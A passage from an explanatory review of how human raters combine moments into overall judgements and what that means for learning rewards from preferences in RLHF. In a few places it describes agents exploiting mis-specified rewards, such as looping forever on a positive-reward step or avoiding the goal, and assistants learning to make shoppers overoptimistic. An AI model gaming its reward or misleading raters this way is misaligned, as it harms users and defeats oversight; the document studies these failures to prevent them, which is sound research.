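Researchers usually ask people to compare segments of the same length, so a choice between bad-bad and bad-bad-mild would never come up. This protects well against errors caused by averaging. If every clip has three steps, a person who averages divides every sum by three, so her preferences match those of someone who adds, but on a smaller scale. Since the plain average predicts ratings about as well as the peak-end rule does, equal lengths may remove a large part of the problem. They don't prevent errors caused by order, because bad-mild and mild-bad are equally long.

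Equal lengths also create a difficulty of their own. If every step reward rises by a constant c, the sum for each n-step segment rises by nc, and the difference between two segments stays the same:

[R(A) + nc] − [R(B) + nc] = R(A) − R(B)

Suppose another patient rates experiences by adding up her step values, which are −8, −4 and 0. Rewards of −2, +2 and +6 fit her equal-length comparisons just as well. A mild step can therefore get a reward of +2 even when the patient has no bias.

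The constant is harmless if every visit lasts equally long, because it changes all totals by the same amount, but it matters if the agent decides when to stop. Knox and colleagues point out that in the task with a reward of −1 per step, raising every reward to +1 makes the agent do best by never reaching its goal. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make all episodes the same length.

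The summing formula also did badly with human data. In a 2022 study, people compared clips of a delivery van that had to reach a destination on a grid. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, an agent trained on these preferences with the summing formula scored −12.7, while one trained with a regret-based formula scored 0.999.

The remedy was to add clips in which the trip ends early and pad them with zero-reward steps after the end. This determines the constant, and the summing formula then produced nearly perfect driving. But Knox and colleagues are not sure people always see the time after an ending as worth nothing. For example, a van that has finished one delivery might be free to start another.

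The same remedy brings back the dental problem. Bad-bad followed by an empty step is as long as bad-bad-mild, but a patient who follows the peak-end rule still evaluates the visits at −8 and −6. Since the empty step has a reward of 0, the mild step again gets +2, which has the wrong sign, even though the same comparison gives the right constant for a person who adds up the steps.

Very short clips would avoid this, because the peak, end, average and sum are all the same for a single step. But short clips contain less information. In simulations by Knox and colleagues in which artificial raters followed the sum exactly, agents learned better from longer clips, up to the tested maximum of twenty steps. People can also still think about what lies outside a short clip, as they did with the delivery van clips, which lasted only three steps.

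### History in the state and errors that cancel

A defender of summed rewards can reply that the state should contain whatever matters, including the worst moment so far. The reward for a step can then be the change it makes to the patient's evaluation. In bad-bad-mild, the rewards are −8 for the first step, 0 for the second and +2 for the third, which add up to −6. A visit with a single mild step and nothing else gets −4. These rewards fit all three of the comparisons that no fixed step rewards could fit. A second mild step at the end adds nothing, so the program can't increase its total by polishing forever.

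This reply is mathematically correct, but it abandons the summing assumption that raters give each kind of step a fixed value, and makes the reward depend on history instead. The researcher also has to know which parts of the history people use, or choose a model that can learn them. A network given only the current frame of a video game can't learn that the same frame should get +2 after a disaster and −4 at the start.

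The program would still add one mild step after drilling, because the patient prefers that. Whether it should add the step depends on which matters more, her overall rating or her feelings during the visit, and we can't decide that by how we define the state.

More ratings would not fix this either, because averaging removes only random errors, which the logistic function already allows for. The patient prefers bad-bad-mild every time, so more data would only make the program's estimate of +2 more certain.

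A systematic bias largely cancels out in one case, when raters give extra weight to the last step and researchers cut equally long clips at random from behaviour in no particular order. Every kind of step then comes last equally often, so the extra weight affects all kinds alike and the learned rewards have roughly the right proportions. The extra weight does not cancel out if the steps have a fixed order, for example if polishing always follows drilling. Extra weight on the worst moment doesn't cancel out in either case, because it always falls on the worst kind of step.

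### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. For a task in which nothing depends on chance, they define the *regret* of a segment as

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the highest return that the agent could still collect from a state. Regret measures how much the agent lost by not acting perfectly, so a faultless segment has a regret of 0. The *regret preference model* keeps the logistic function and gives the segment with less regret the higher probability.

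Suppose an agent loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summing formula gives even odds, but the regret model gives a 98% probability that a person prefers the segment that moves towards the goal. When outcomes are random, the definition uses the average outcome of each action, so buying a lottery ticket can count as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

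To find out which formula describes people better, the researchers recruited online workers and taught them the delivery game. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, each coin added $1, and each roadblock subtracted $1. The workers then compared pairs of clips. The researchers kept the 50 of 143 workers who passed a test of understanding and never preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. Those 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

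Knox and colleagues knew the rewards in the game, so they could calculate the sum and the regret of every clip and test how well each predicted the workers' choices. The table shows the prediction error of each formula, where lower is better, and a rough conversion of that error into the probability the formula typically gave to a worker's actual choice.

| Formula | Prediction error | Typical probability of the actual choice |
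|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start, sum and end with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model predicted the choices better than the sum did, though neither predicted them closely. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller for randomly selected clips.

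In the last row, with the weight of the summed rewards set to 1, the prospects at the end of a clip had a weight of 0.94 and the prospects at the start had −0.53. The summing formula sets both to 0, and the regret model sets them to 1 and −1. The workers therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, and they gave its starting position about half the weight that the regret model does.

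This is direct evidence that people do not judge clips only by the rewards inside them, but it does not show that they overweight the worst or the last step. The regret of a clip is also a sum over its steps, with equal weights, and the study did not test for the effects of peaks or order within a clip.

The practical difference between the formulas was also smaller than the theory suggests. Once the data included trips that end early, both formulas led to nearly perfect driving with about 180 or more preferences. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often.

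Knox and colleagues (2024) explain why the summing formula can work so well despite describing people badly. If people judge by regret but a researcher fits a sum, what the researcher calls a step's reward is the negative of its regret. In the example with the goal, that is 0 for a step in the right direction and −2 for a step in the wrong one. The best action in every state gets 0 and every worse action gets less, so an agent that maximises the total still acts optimally.

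With limited data, the estimates are slightly off. If some loop that returns to its starting point has a positive estimated total, the agent can go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it would do better to continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, the sign of the best loop's total predicted well when the mistaken formula would do worse. Knox and colleagues conclude the mistake is "typically not ruinous", provided the data include steps after the end, but they warn against relying on it.

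The endless polishing is also a loop with a positive total, since each pass adds 2. But the reassuring proof assumes that people judge by regret, and the dental patient doesn't. More data would shrink a small estimation error, but her +2 would remain.

### Endings as forecasts

Raters may sometimes give heavy weight to the end of a clip because they are predicting what will happen next. If a clip stops while a car is speeding towards a wall, a sensible viewer rates it badly even though it shows no crash.

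Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build a preference model on this idea. They score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = sum of rewards + V(end)

Here V(end) is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes a single step to the left edge of a grid, and in another it takes two steps towards the treasure. The summing formula scores the shorter clip higher because its total penalty is smaller. A person who believes the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer clip, but a person who thinks the robot will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer the shorter one.

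Regret is a poor model of choices based on such mistaken beliefs. If a person chooses a path to the left edge of a grid because she wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, an agent that uses regret and assumes she knows the true layout can only conclude that she values the left edge for its own sake. With the bootstrapped return, the agent attributes her choice to a mistaken forecast and doesn't change its estimate of her goal.

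Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward in this model represents the person's goals if a reward function can express her preferences between complete futures, and if she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single picture of how the world works. The model also covers people who consider only the rewards in a clip, since their forecasts are 0. But the proof assumes that a summed reward can represent a person's goals, so it can't show that such a reward exists for someone who violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition.

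In the dental example, a forecast could explain an end effect but not the influence of the peak. If the patient adds up her feelings and expects the future to be 2 points better after a mild step than after a bad one, she will choose bad-mild over mild-bad 88% of the time, exactly as a peak-end rater would. But no combination of step rewards and forecasts reproduces all three comparisons that ruled out the simple sum. Under the peak-end rule, a final step counts half as much after a bad step as it does alone, and a forecast that depends only on the final state can't change the step's weight in this way.

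Foresight can't explain every end effect found in the laboratory. The men who watched streams of coins knew that only the total counted, and some still gave too much weight to the last coins. Foresight better explains how people judge clips cut from a game that is still going on. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned from such clips seemed to reflect events people expected.

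One way to test this explanation is to change what people expect. In a human study, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that telling people about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences between clips. Such information would not affect a fixed habit of overweighting the last moment.

Dandekar and colleagues also show why the forecasts matter, using the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A person who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but if the trained car drives imperfectly, following her preference may send it over the edge. In a simplified setting, they prove that overestimating or underestimating one action by δ reduces the trained agent's expected return by at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95,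 this limit is twenty times δ.

Researchers can also remove the need for a forecast by showing complete runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use whole runs instead of short segments to reduce errors from a wrong preference model. If two runs start in the same place, both reach an end and chance plays no part, the regret model and the summing formula give the same probabilities. But raters have more moments to remember and combine in a whole run, so peaks, endings and duration neglect may affect their ratings more.

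### Learning algorithms that overvalue peaks

A learning algorithm can also overweight peaks without any human rater. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network learn the value of two paths, each ten steps long. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81.

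The network learned by comparing its predictions with what happened next and correcting them. Algorithms of this type often use *eligibility traces*, which pass part of each correction back to earlier steps. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far back the corrections reach. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network assigned a higher value to the peaked path than to the steady one.

Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the corrections. A reward of 10 causes a large error, and the simplest training method changes the network in proportion to the error. Because all the states share the same connections, one large change can outweigh many small ones. The bias vanished when they used RMSprop, which scales down changes when recent ones have been large.

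They go further and claim to have explained the human peak-end rule, as a property of any system that learns in this way without such scaling. The experiment gives little support for this:

- It includes no human data.
- Both paths are ten steps long, so it can't show duration neglect.
- The last reward is always 6, so its influence can't be separated from that of the peak.

The training formula even reduces the influence of the ending. It weights the error at each step by a power of λ, so when λ is 0.5, the last step has less than a hundredth of the weight of the third step. A model of the human rule would need to give the ending more weight.

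The network also learned from 1,000 repetitions, whereas patients rated a colonoscopy after having it once. People show the same pattern when they judge printed profiles, where they can see all the numbers and have nothing to learn by trial and error.

The finding suggests a second source of error in machine learning. Even if researchers recovered the right reward for every step, an agent trained with these settings could still overvalue a path with one large reward. But this error is easier to fix than a rater's bias, because a different training method removes it without new data from people.

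## What ratings of searches, videos and conversations show

The delivery-van study showed that people judge a clip by more than the rewards in it, but it did not show whether they give extra weight to the worst or last step. Testing this requires ratings of both the parts and the whole of the same interaction, which researchers have collected for search engines, streamed video and chatbots. Participants in these studies mostly rated how well a system performed, so their ratings are closer to those used in machine learning than ratings of pain or happiness are.

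### Web searches and streamed video

A search session is the series of queries a person types for one task, such as planning a trip. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study of people working on complex search tasks. Their satisfaction with a session was most closely related to their satisfaction with its last query, which the paper calls a recency effect.

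The study also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session, which makes the recency result harder to interpret. Suppose a searcher gets a mediocre page of results after three useless ones and rates it highly out of relief. Her rating of the last query reflects the earlier queries too, so it could match her rating of the session especially well even if she gave every query equal weight when rating the session.

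For video, the best-known rule for combining moments into one rating is ITU-T P.1203, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union. It predicts how viewers will rate a streaming session on a scale from 1 to 5. Software estimates the quality of each second from technical data about the stream. The formula then averages these scores, giving extra weight to late seconds and to bad ones, and subtracts points for interruptions while the video loads.

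Engineers fitted the standard's formula to viewers' overall ratings, so its weights are some evidence that late and bad moments count for more. But software generates the scores for individual seconds. If a blurry picture annoys viewers more after ten minutes than after one, the formula will need extra weight on late seconds even if viewers simply average their own feelings.

### Chatbots without a task

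In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had the same people rate chatbots both during and after a conversation. American crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots while playing a character described in two sentences. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ended after six messages from each side. After each reply, the worker ticked boxes to show whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on three similar questions. Each chatbot received about 68 final ratings.

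The researchers averaged the three answers at each point and estimated the weight of every turn:

final rating = constant + b₁ × turn 1 + b₂ × turn 2 + … + b₆ × turn 6

The six coefficients were generally larger for later turns. They would have been about the same if the workers had given every reply equal weight. Smith and colleagues suggest a possible recency bias, because workers may remember the latest replies best.

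Another possible reason for the opening turns' small coefficients is that most of these turns contained greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a chatbot. When other workers chose between replies from two chatbots, the better chatbot tended to win about half the time in the first turn or two and more often after that. A worker who ignored the greetings and weighted everything else equally would also produce smaller coefficients for the early turns.

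Ratings of late replies can also include judgements about the conversation so far. A worker who withholds a tick from the sixth reply may be objecting that it repeats or contradicts the second. If so, there is good reason to give that rating extra weight, because it covers more than one reply.

### When the last turn decides the outcome

In many conversations, people want something specific, and the last turn often determines whether they get it. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied 40 conversations in which one person asks another to recommend a film. They treated the person recommending films as the system. The raters were 32 crowdworkers who had not taken part in the conversations, and five of them read each one.

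The readers first rated three of the system's replies from 1 to 3 for relevance and for interest. They then moved to a new page, from which they could not go back, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The overall rating had an average correlation of 0.56 with relevance and 0.36 with interest. A suggestion that the user accepted affected the overall rating more in the final turn than in earlier turns.

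This looks like a recency effect, but the readers may simply have cared whether the user found a film. Suppose a reader follows this rule:

overall rating = mean relevance of the three replies + 2 points if the user accepts a film

The conversation ends when the user accepts a suggestion or gives up, so only the last reply can bring the two extra points.

| Relevance of the replies | User accepts a film | Mean relevance | Overall rating |
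|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3-3-1 | No | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 1-1-3 | Yes | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 3-3-3 | Yes | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Improving the first reply from 1 to 3 raises the overall rating by 0.67, while the same improvement in the last reply raises it by 2.67. A researcher who estimated weights from such ratings would find that the last reply counted four times as much as the first, although the reader gives no reply extra weight for its position.

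Several of Siro and colleagues' results support this explanation. The relevance ratings accounted for 57% of the variance in overall ratings, and adding the readers' judgement of whether the system had completed its task raised this to 76%. Readers also gave a satisfactory overall rating to 64% of the conversations they considered inefficient, and their comments indicate that extra turns did not matter much as long as the user got a suggestion. About 11% of the comments mentioned success at the end, such as a good film that came up only in the last turn.

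The readers judged task completion and gave their overall rating on the same page, which weakens this evidence. Someone who liked a conversation in general may have been more generous on both.

Success could explain the result for web searches too. People stop searching when they have found what they want or have lost hope of finding it, so the last query often shows how the search turned out. A searcher who gives it the most weight may be rating the session sensibly. In the cold-water and colonoscopy experiments, by contrast, the researchers controlled the ending, and a milder one did not mean that the student or patient had achieved anything.

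The small talk in Smith and colleagues' study and ordinary streamed videos have no task that the last moment could complete. If people give extra weight to late moments in those cases, it must be for some reason other than finishing a task.

### Early turns in search conversations

If success is what matters, ratings should give extra weight to the turn that decides the outcome, even when that turn comes early. Someone who asks an assistant to book a table may get the booking in the second turn and a vague answer about parking in the fifth. If she mainly cares about the table, the vague answer should have little effect on her overall rating, but a recency effect would give it extra weight and lower the rating.

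One study did find that early turns carried extra weight in ratings of whole conversations. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had 51 people in China bring their own questions to a chat service, where 25 people looked up the answers and replied as if they were an automated assistant. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated each turn from 0 to 4, then rated the whole conversation on the same scale. Nine outside annotators later read the conversations and also rated the turns first, then the whole.

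Chu and colleagues tested several ways of combining the turn ratings. They took pairs of conversations by the same user, one that she had rated satisfactory overall (3 or 4) and one that she had not (0 to 2), and tried to predict which was the satisfactory one, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Ratings used for the prediction | Plain mean of the turns | Mean weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
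| The user's own | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| The outside annotators' | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Chu and colleagues found that predictions improved when early turns had more weight. Smith and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason for Chu and colleagues' result is that people open a search conversation with their main question and use later turns for follow-ups. Chu and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the idea that people care most about the turn in which they get what they came for.

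However, the advantage over the plain mean was small: 1.2 percentage points with the users' own ratings and 1.5 with the annotators'. The researchers had tried many settings for the weights, which made a small improvement by chance more likely. Neither weighted mean did significantly better than the researchers' baseline, the plain median.

The users' high score also partly reflects the procedure. Users rated every turn just before rating the whole conversation, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led users to consult their earlier answers. A user who is unsure how to rate a conversation can easily look at three 4s and a 2 and settle on a 3. The study shows that a plain average can predict overall ratings well, but people may rely on an average less when they haven't been asked to rate each turn first.

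### Participants and outside readers

Many researchers collect ratings from people who read a conversation rather than from the person who had it. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups' ratings of 687 spoken conversations between real users and an automated assistant. Users rated each conversation at the end. Annotators then marked each of the assistant's replies as 1 if they saw no problem with it and 0 if they did, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

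The average of the marks for individual turns agreed reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings but not with the users'. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators could reread the conversation, while users had only heard it and could forget what happened. They also found that later turns affected overall ratings more than earlier ones.

Memory may well contribute to the difference, but different standards alone could also produce it. The annotators rated the individual turns and also gave one of the two sets of overall ratings. If their standards differed from the users', their turn ratings would fit their own overall ratings better than the users', even if everyone combined the turns in the same way.

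Chu and colleagues' results suggest that differences between users' and annotators' standards matter a great deal. The plain mean of users' own turn ratings correctly predicted their overall preferences 87% of the time, while the mean of annotators' turn ratings did so only 67% of the time. Users may have made their ratings more consistent by consulting their earlier answers, but the gap also fits other evidence that the two groups noticed different things. The researchers examined 33 conversations on which the user and annotators differed by at least two points. Users' most common reason for a low rating was that replies were too short to be useful. Others objected to an aggressive tone or to slow replies, which annotators don't experience when they read a finished transcript.

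Users may therefore be averaging their own impressions of the turns even when annotators' ratings of each turn don't predict users' ratings of the whole conversation. To learn how a person combines the turns, a researcher needs that person's own rating of each one.

### A poor turn in a conversation with an assistant

*SENSE-7*, a more recent dataset with both kinds of rating, concerns empathy. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) recruited employees of a large technology company to use an AI assistant for about four weeks, whenever they felt they needed help. Each of the 109 participants who completed the study had at least five conversations with one of four assistants, built on language models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 families. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns. About 44% were requests for information or help with a task, 30% concerned personal issues, and 26% work issues.

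After each conversation, participants rated the empathy of each of the assistant's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), overall and on seven dimensions, such as whether the assistant had understood their feelings or remembered what they had said. They could also mark empathy as not relevant to a reply. They then rated the entire conversation on the same seven dimensions, and the researchers averaged these answers into one overall rating.

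Conversations with at least one turn rated poor or very poor got overall ratings slightly more than one standard deviation lower than other conversations (d = 1.142). After adjustment for the assistant, the topic, and the participant's characteristics and mood, the difference was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. By comparison, the assistant instructed to be empathetic scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three.

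One participant told the assistant that its seven suggestions for managing several projects were overwhelming. The assistant apologised and gave three more. The participant rated the reply poor and called its empathy superficial.

Suh and colleagues conclude that even a single poor turn substantially reduces a conversation's overall rating. That would fit the peak-end rule's extra weight on the worst moment, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one poor turn, because it groups together all conversations with at least one, including those in which most turns were poor.

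Plain averaging could also produce a difference of this size. Participants considered empathy relevant to 46% of the replies, or between four and five in a typical conversation. Suppose someone rates five replies and gives each a 4. Changing one of those ratings to a 2 lowers the mean by 0.4 points, and changing two lowers it by 0.8. The observed difference of 0.66 points is between these reductions, and averaging could produce a larger one if the assistant's other replies were also worse than usual.

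However, participants usually rated a poor turn as poor on only some of the seven dimensions, which would lower the mean by less than in this example. The poor turns may therefore have had more influence than they would in an average. To test this, a researcher would have to compare conversations with the same average turn rating, as Scharbert and colleagues did with moments of happiness. Suh and colleagues' model doesn't include that average or the position of the poor turn, so it can't show whether poor turns have this extra influence or whether a bad reply matters more at the end. Their dataset contains the ratings needed to test both.

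The order of the questions raises another doubt, because participants rated the replies after the conversation, when they already knew how it had turned out. Someone who left disappointed may have rated an ordinary reply lower than she would have at the time. In that case, her opinion of the conversation lowered her ratings of the replies, as well as the reverse.

The ratings also measure perceived empathy, which is related to satisfaction but not the same. The overall empathy rating correlated at 0.62 with participants' agreement that they had completed their task, and at 0.60 with wanting to use the assistant again for the same purpose. A reply that fails to solve someone's problem may seem less caring, so task success could also influence these ratings.

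### Labels that assume an answer

Some recent work labels conversations by assuming a rule for how individual turns combine into an overall score, so the labels can't serve as evidence for that rule. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks how well automatic methods estimate users' satisfaction with programming help. The public chat logs it uses contain no overall ratings from users, so a team made up mainly of student annotators gave 112 conversations an overall score "by applying the recency effect from psychology".

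The annotators agreed with one another more than 70% of the time, but this shows only that they applied the instruction in similar ways. Language models tended to score the same conversations higher than the annotators did. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as excessive optimism. But a method that weighted all the turns equally would also look too optimistic by this standard for a conversation that started well and ended badly, even if the user would have agreed with its score.

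Other researchers score only the end of a conversation. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 language models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, using 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the users' messages. In the 419 conversations with several turns, AI judges see the full exchange but score only the model's final reply. Rein and colleagues reason that a criterion met only in an earlier, abandoned turn doesn't help the user. They based this rule on what they think a good response requires, not on evidence about how users rate conversations. The rule is open to question because the user has also read the earlier replies.

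Using a plain average of turn ratings to represent a whole conversation also assumes that every turn counts equally. In a separate part of their study, Suh and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise how empathetic a conversation had seemed to the user. They used the average of the user's turn ratings as the correct answer, although they also had the user's rating of the whole conversation. A model that learned to match this average perfectly would still miss any extra influence that one poor reply had on the user's overall opinion.

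*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few key turns may dominate a user's final experience. Testing this requires ratings of both the single turns and the whole conversation from the same users. The paper uses 6,474 replies that 90 people rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. The overall ratings it uses for an additional check come from a different collection of conversations, which doesn't have the same ratings of single turns. A researcher could ask the 90 planners to rate their whole conversations as well, preferably without first showing them their ratings of the turns.

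## Ways to learn from ratings that are not sums

Researchers who train systems on people's judgements don't have to assume that people rate an experience by adding up its steps. They can fit a more flexible formula, collect other kinds of ratings, teach people to judge by a particular rule, or correct the ratings afterwards.

### Reward models with weights and memory

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, keep the logistic function of the standard preference model but replace the sum of rewards with a weighted one:

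value of a segment = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns a reward rₜ and a weight wₜ for each step t from people's choices between pairs of segments. The reward depends on everything in the segment up to step t, so polishing can get a different reward after drilling than at the start of a dental visit. The weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps.

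The weights in a segment always add up to 1, so the segment's value is a weighted average and the model can reproduce the peak-end rule. The dental patient rates bad-bad at −8 and bad-bad-mild at −6, so the summing formula had to assign the mild step a reward of +2. The new formula can assign the step its true value of −4, but it can also assign +2.

| Weights on bad, bad, mild | Rewards | Value of the visit | Sum of the rewards |
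|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | −8, −8, −4 | −6 | −20 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −8, −8, +2 | −6 | −14 |

Both rows fit the patient's choices equally well, so we can't tell from them which row is right. But the rows can lead to opposite behaviour, because Kim and colleagues train the agent on the rewards alone, without the weights. Without the mild step, the rewards sum to −16. An agent trained on the first row would therefore end the visit after the drilling, while one trained on the second would add polishing.

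The model did well when Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to get through a maze, hop or walk, or handle objects with an arm. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips for each dataset themselves. The table compares agents trained on three reward models with agents that had the task's true reward.

| Task | True reward | Plain sum | Sum of rewards with memory | Preference Transformer |
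|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain was largest in the mazes and small for the robot arm. On one of the four arm tasks, the plain sum did better, at 91 compared with 87.

These scores don't show that the model captured a human bias, because it also performed well when a program produced the labels by adding up the true rewards. The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with the program's on some tasks, so the human labels probably contained something that a sum misses, but that could be good judgment rather than bias. In the mazes, for example, the researchers considered which way the robot was heading, which the program didn't do. A one-legged robot trained with the model also learned to do a double backflip, which an agent with ordinary step rewards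 failed to learn. The reward for a second rotation has to depend on whether the first has happened, so history matters there because of the task.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the equal weights but give the reward model a memory, called a hidden state, which it updates after every step. In one of their tasks, a treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key. The recorded state contains only the agent's position, so the reward model has to learn to track whether the agent has the key.

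The agent receives this memory along with the reward, because it can't plan to fetch the key without a record of whether it already has it. In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, agents chose their actions from the current state alone, even though their rewards depended on history.

Early and colleagues used labels calculated by a program, so their experiments show that a network can recover a history-dependent rule but not that people use one. They also point out that the hidden state could represent a rater's mood, a bias such as the peak-end rule, or a reasonable preference about the order of events. We can't tell which of these a network has learned just from how well it predicts the labels.

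In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried a model inspired by the peak-end rule, but a simpler model worked better. They used data from 120 people, who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects and could stop it to correct its path. In the "peak-and-drop" model, a person's opinion of the robot's behaviour rises to a peak and then falls until she steps in. Nobody observes the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating when it happened and re-estimating the person's values. In the simpler model, her opinion falls the whole time.

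Wang and Fitzgerald compared variants of the models on 876 corrections. The simpler model predicted the time until the person stepped in with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for peak-and-drop, and it was also better at inferring the person's goal. These models describe how a person's opinion changes before they intervene, whereas the peak-end rule concerns how people rate an experience afterwards, so the result isn't evidence against the rule. The study also didn't use either model to control a robot.

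### Rating the parts instead of the whole

Moment ratings avoid the problem of how people combine moments, because the researcher can combine the ratings by any rule. But rating during an activity interrupts it, and rating a recording afterwards roughly doubles the session's length. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by having people label only the turning points.

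One method measures arousal, or how excited a player feels during a video game. A model trained on other players' data predicts when arousal will start to rise or fall. The player then labels clips of at least five seconds around those points, and software fills the gaps between clips with straight lines.

In one study, 25 people each played a two-minute shooting game three times. They labelled one recording in full and only the selected clips of the other two. For one of those two, they watched each clip once before labelling it. They found labelling clips with these previews less tiring than full labelling and were more confident in their labels, and 16 of the 25 liked it best. Labelling clips without previews offered little benefit, and 12 people liked it least.

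The method with previews was not reliably faster. The clips covered about 68% of a recording on average, so watching every clip twice could take 136% of the recording's length.

To find out how much information the method loses, Moon and colleagues took each player's full set of labels, kept only those around the turning points and filled in the rest. The result agreed with the original at 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both versions came from the same labels, so this figure doesn't include any errors people make when they label short clips out of context.

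The peak-end rule is part of the researchers' reason for labelling only the turning points. Labelling only those points makes sense for predicting an overall rating, but a researcher who wants to calculate total utility also needs to know how the person felt between them.

Labels for single steps also have to be reliable. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians rate the safety of 492 chatbot replies in simulated suicide and self-harm crises. They measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

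kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the clinicians agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was about 0.03 for the safety of each reply and about 0.05 for whether the reply was fit to send. When the same clinicians labelled the final replies in these conversations, kappa was 0.64. Rein and colleagues had planned to use the labels to see whether models got worse over a conversation, but abandoned that analysis.

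The comparison doesn't prove that people are bad at judging single turns, because the questions were different. The clinicians gave a general opinion about the safety of every reply, but for the final reply they answered specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave the number of a crisis line.

Kappa can also be low when people mostly agree. Suppose two clinicians each call 95% of replies safe. They would agree on about 90.5% of replies by chance, so if they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Similarly, clinicians agreed on 86% of judgements about whether a final reply avoided moralising, but kappa was only 0.21.

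Their results do suggest asking specific questions. Clinicians agreed on about 90% of judgements about whether a reply contained the right crisis resources, but on only 75% about whether it recognised the user's distress. Some may have wanted the reply to acknowledge the distress explicitly, while others accepted a reply that only acted on it. Specific questions would probably make labels for single turns more reliable, but writing them takes a lot of work. The benchmark needed 6,901 criteria for its 718 conversations.

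Developers can also wait to collect ratings until the rater knows the consequences. A shopper who rates an assistant's advice immediately has to predict whether the product will suit her, and an assistant trained on such ratings can learn to make shoppers overoptimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore simulates what happens after the advice and shows raters the outcome before they give feedback. In tests with advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, this produced better-aligned assistants than immediate feedback did.

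Hindsight corrects mistaken forecasts, but it doesn't make people count every moment equally. It could even give the outcome more influence, just as students in Rozin and Stellar's study rated Alex's happiness lower after learning that the drug had been discredited. The method also requires researchers to simulate the outcome realistically or wait for the real one.

### Teaching people to judge by a chosen rule

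Researchers can also keep a simple formula and try to make people's judgements fit it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this with a delivery-van game. They tried to get people to judge clips by the sum of their rewards or by their regret, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

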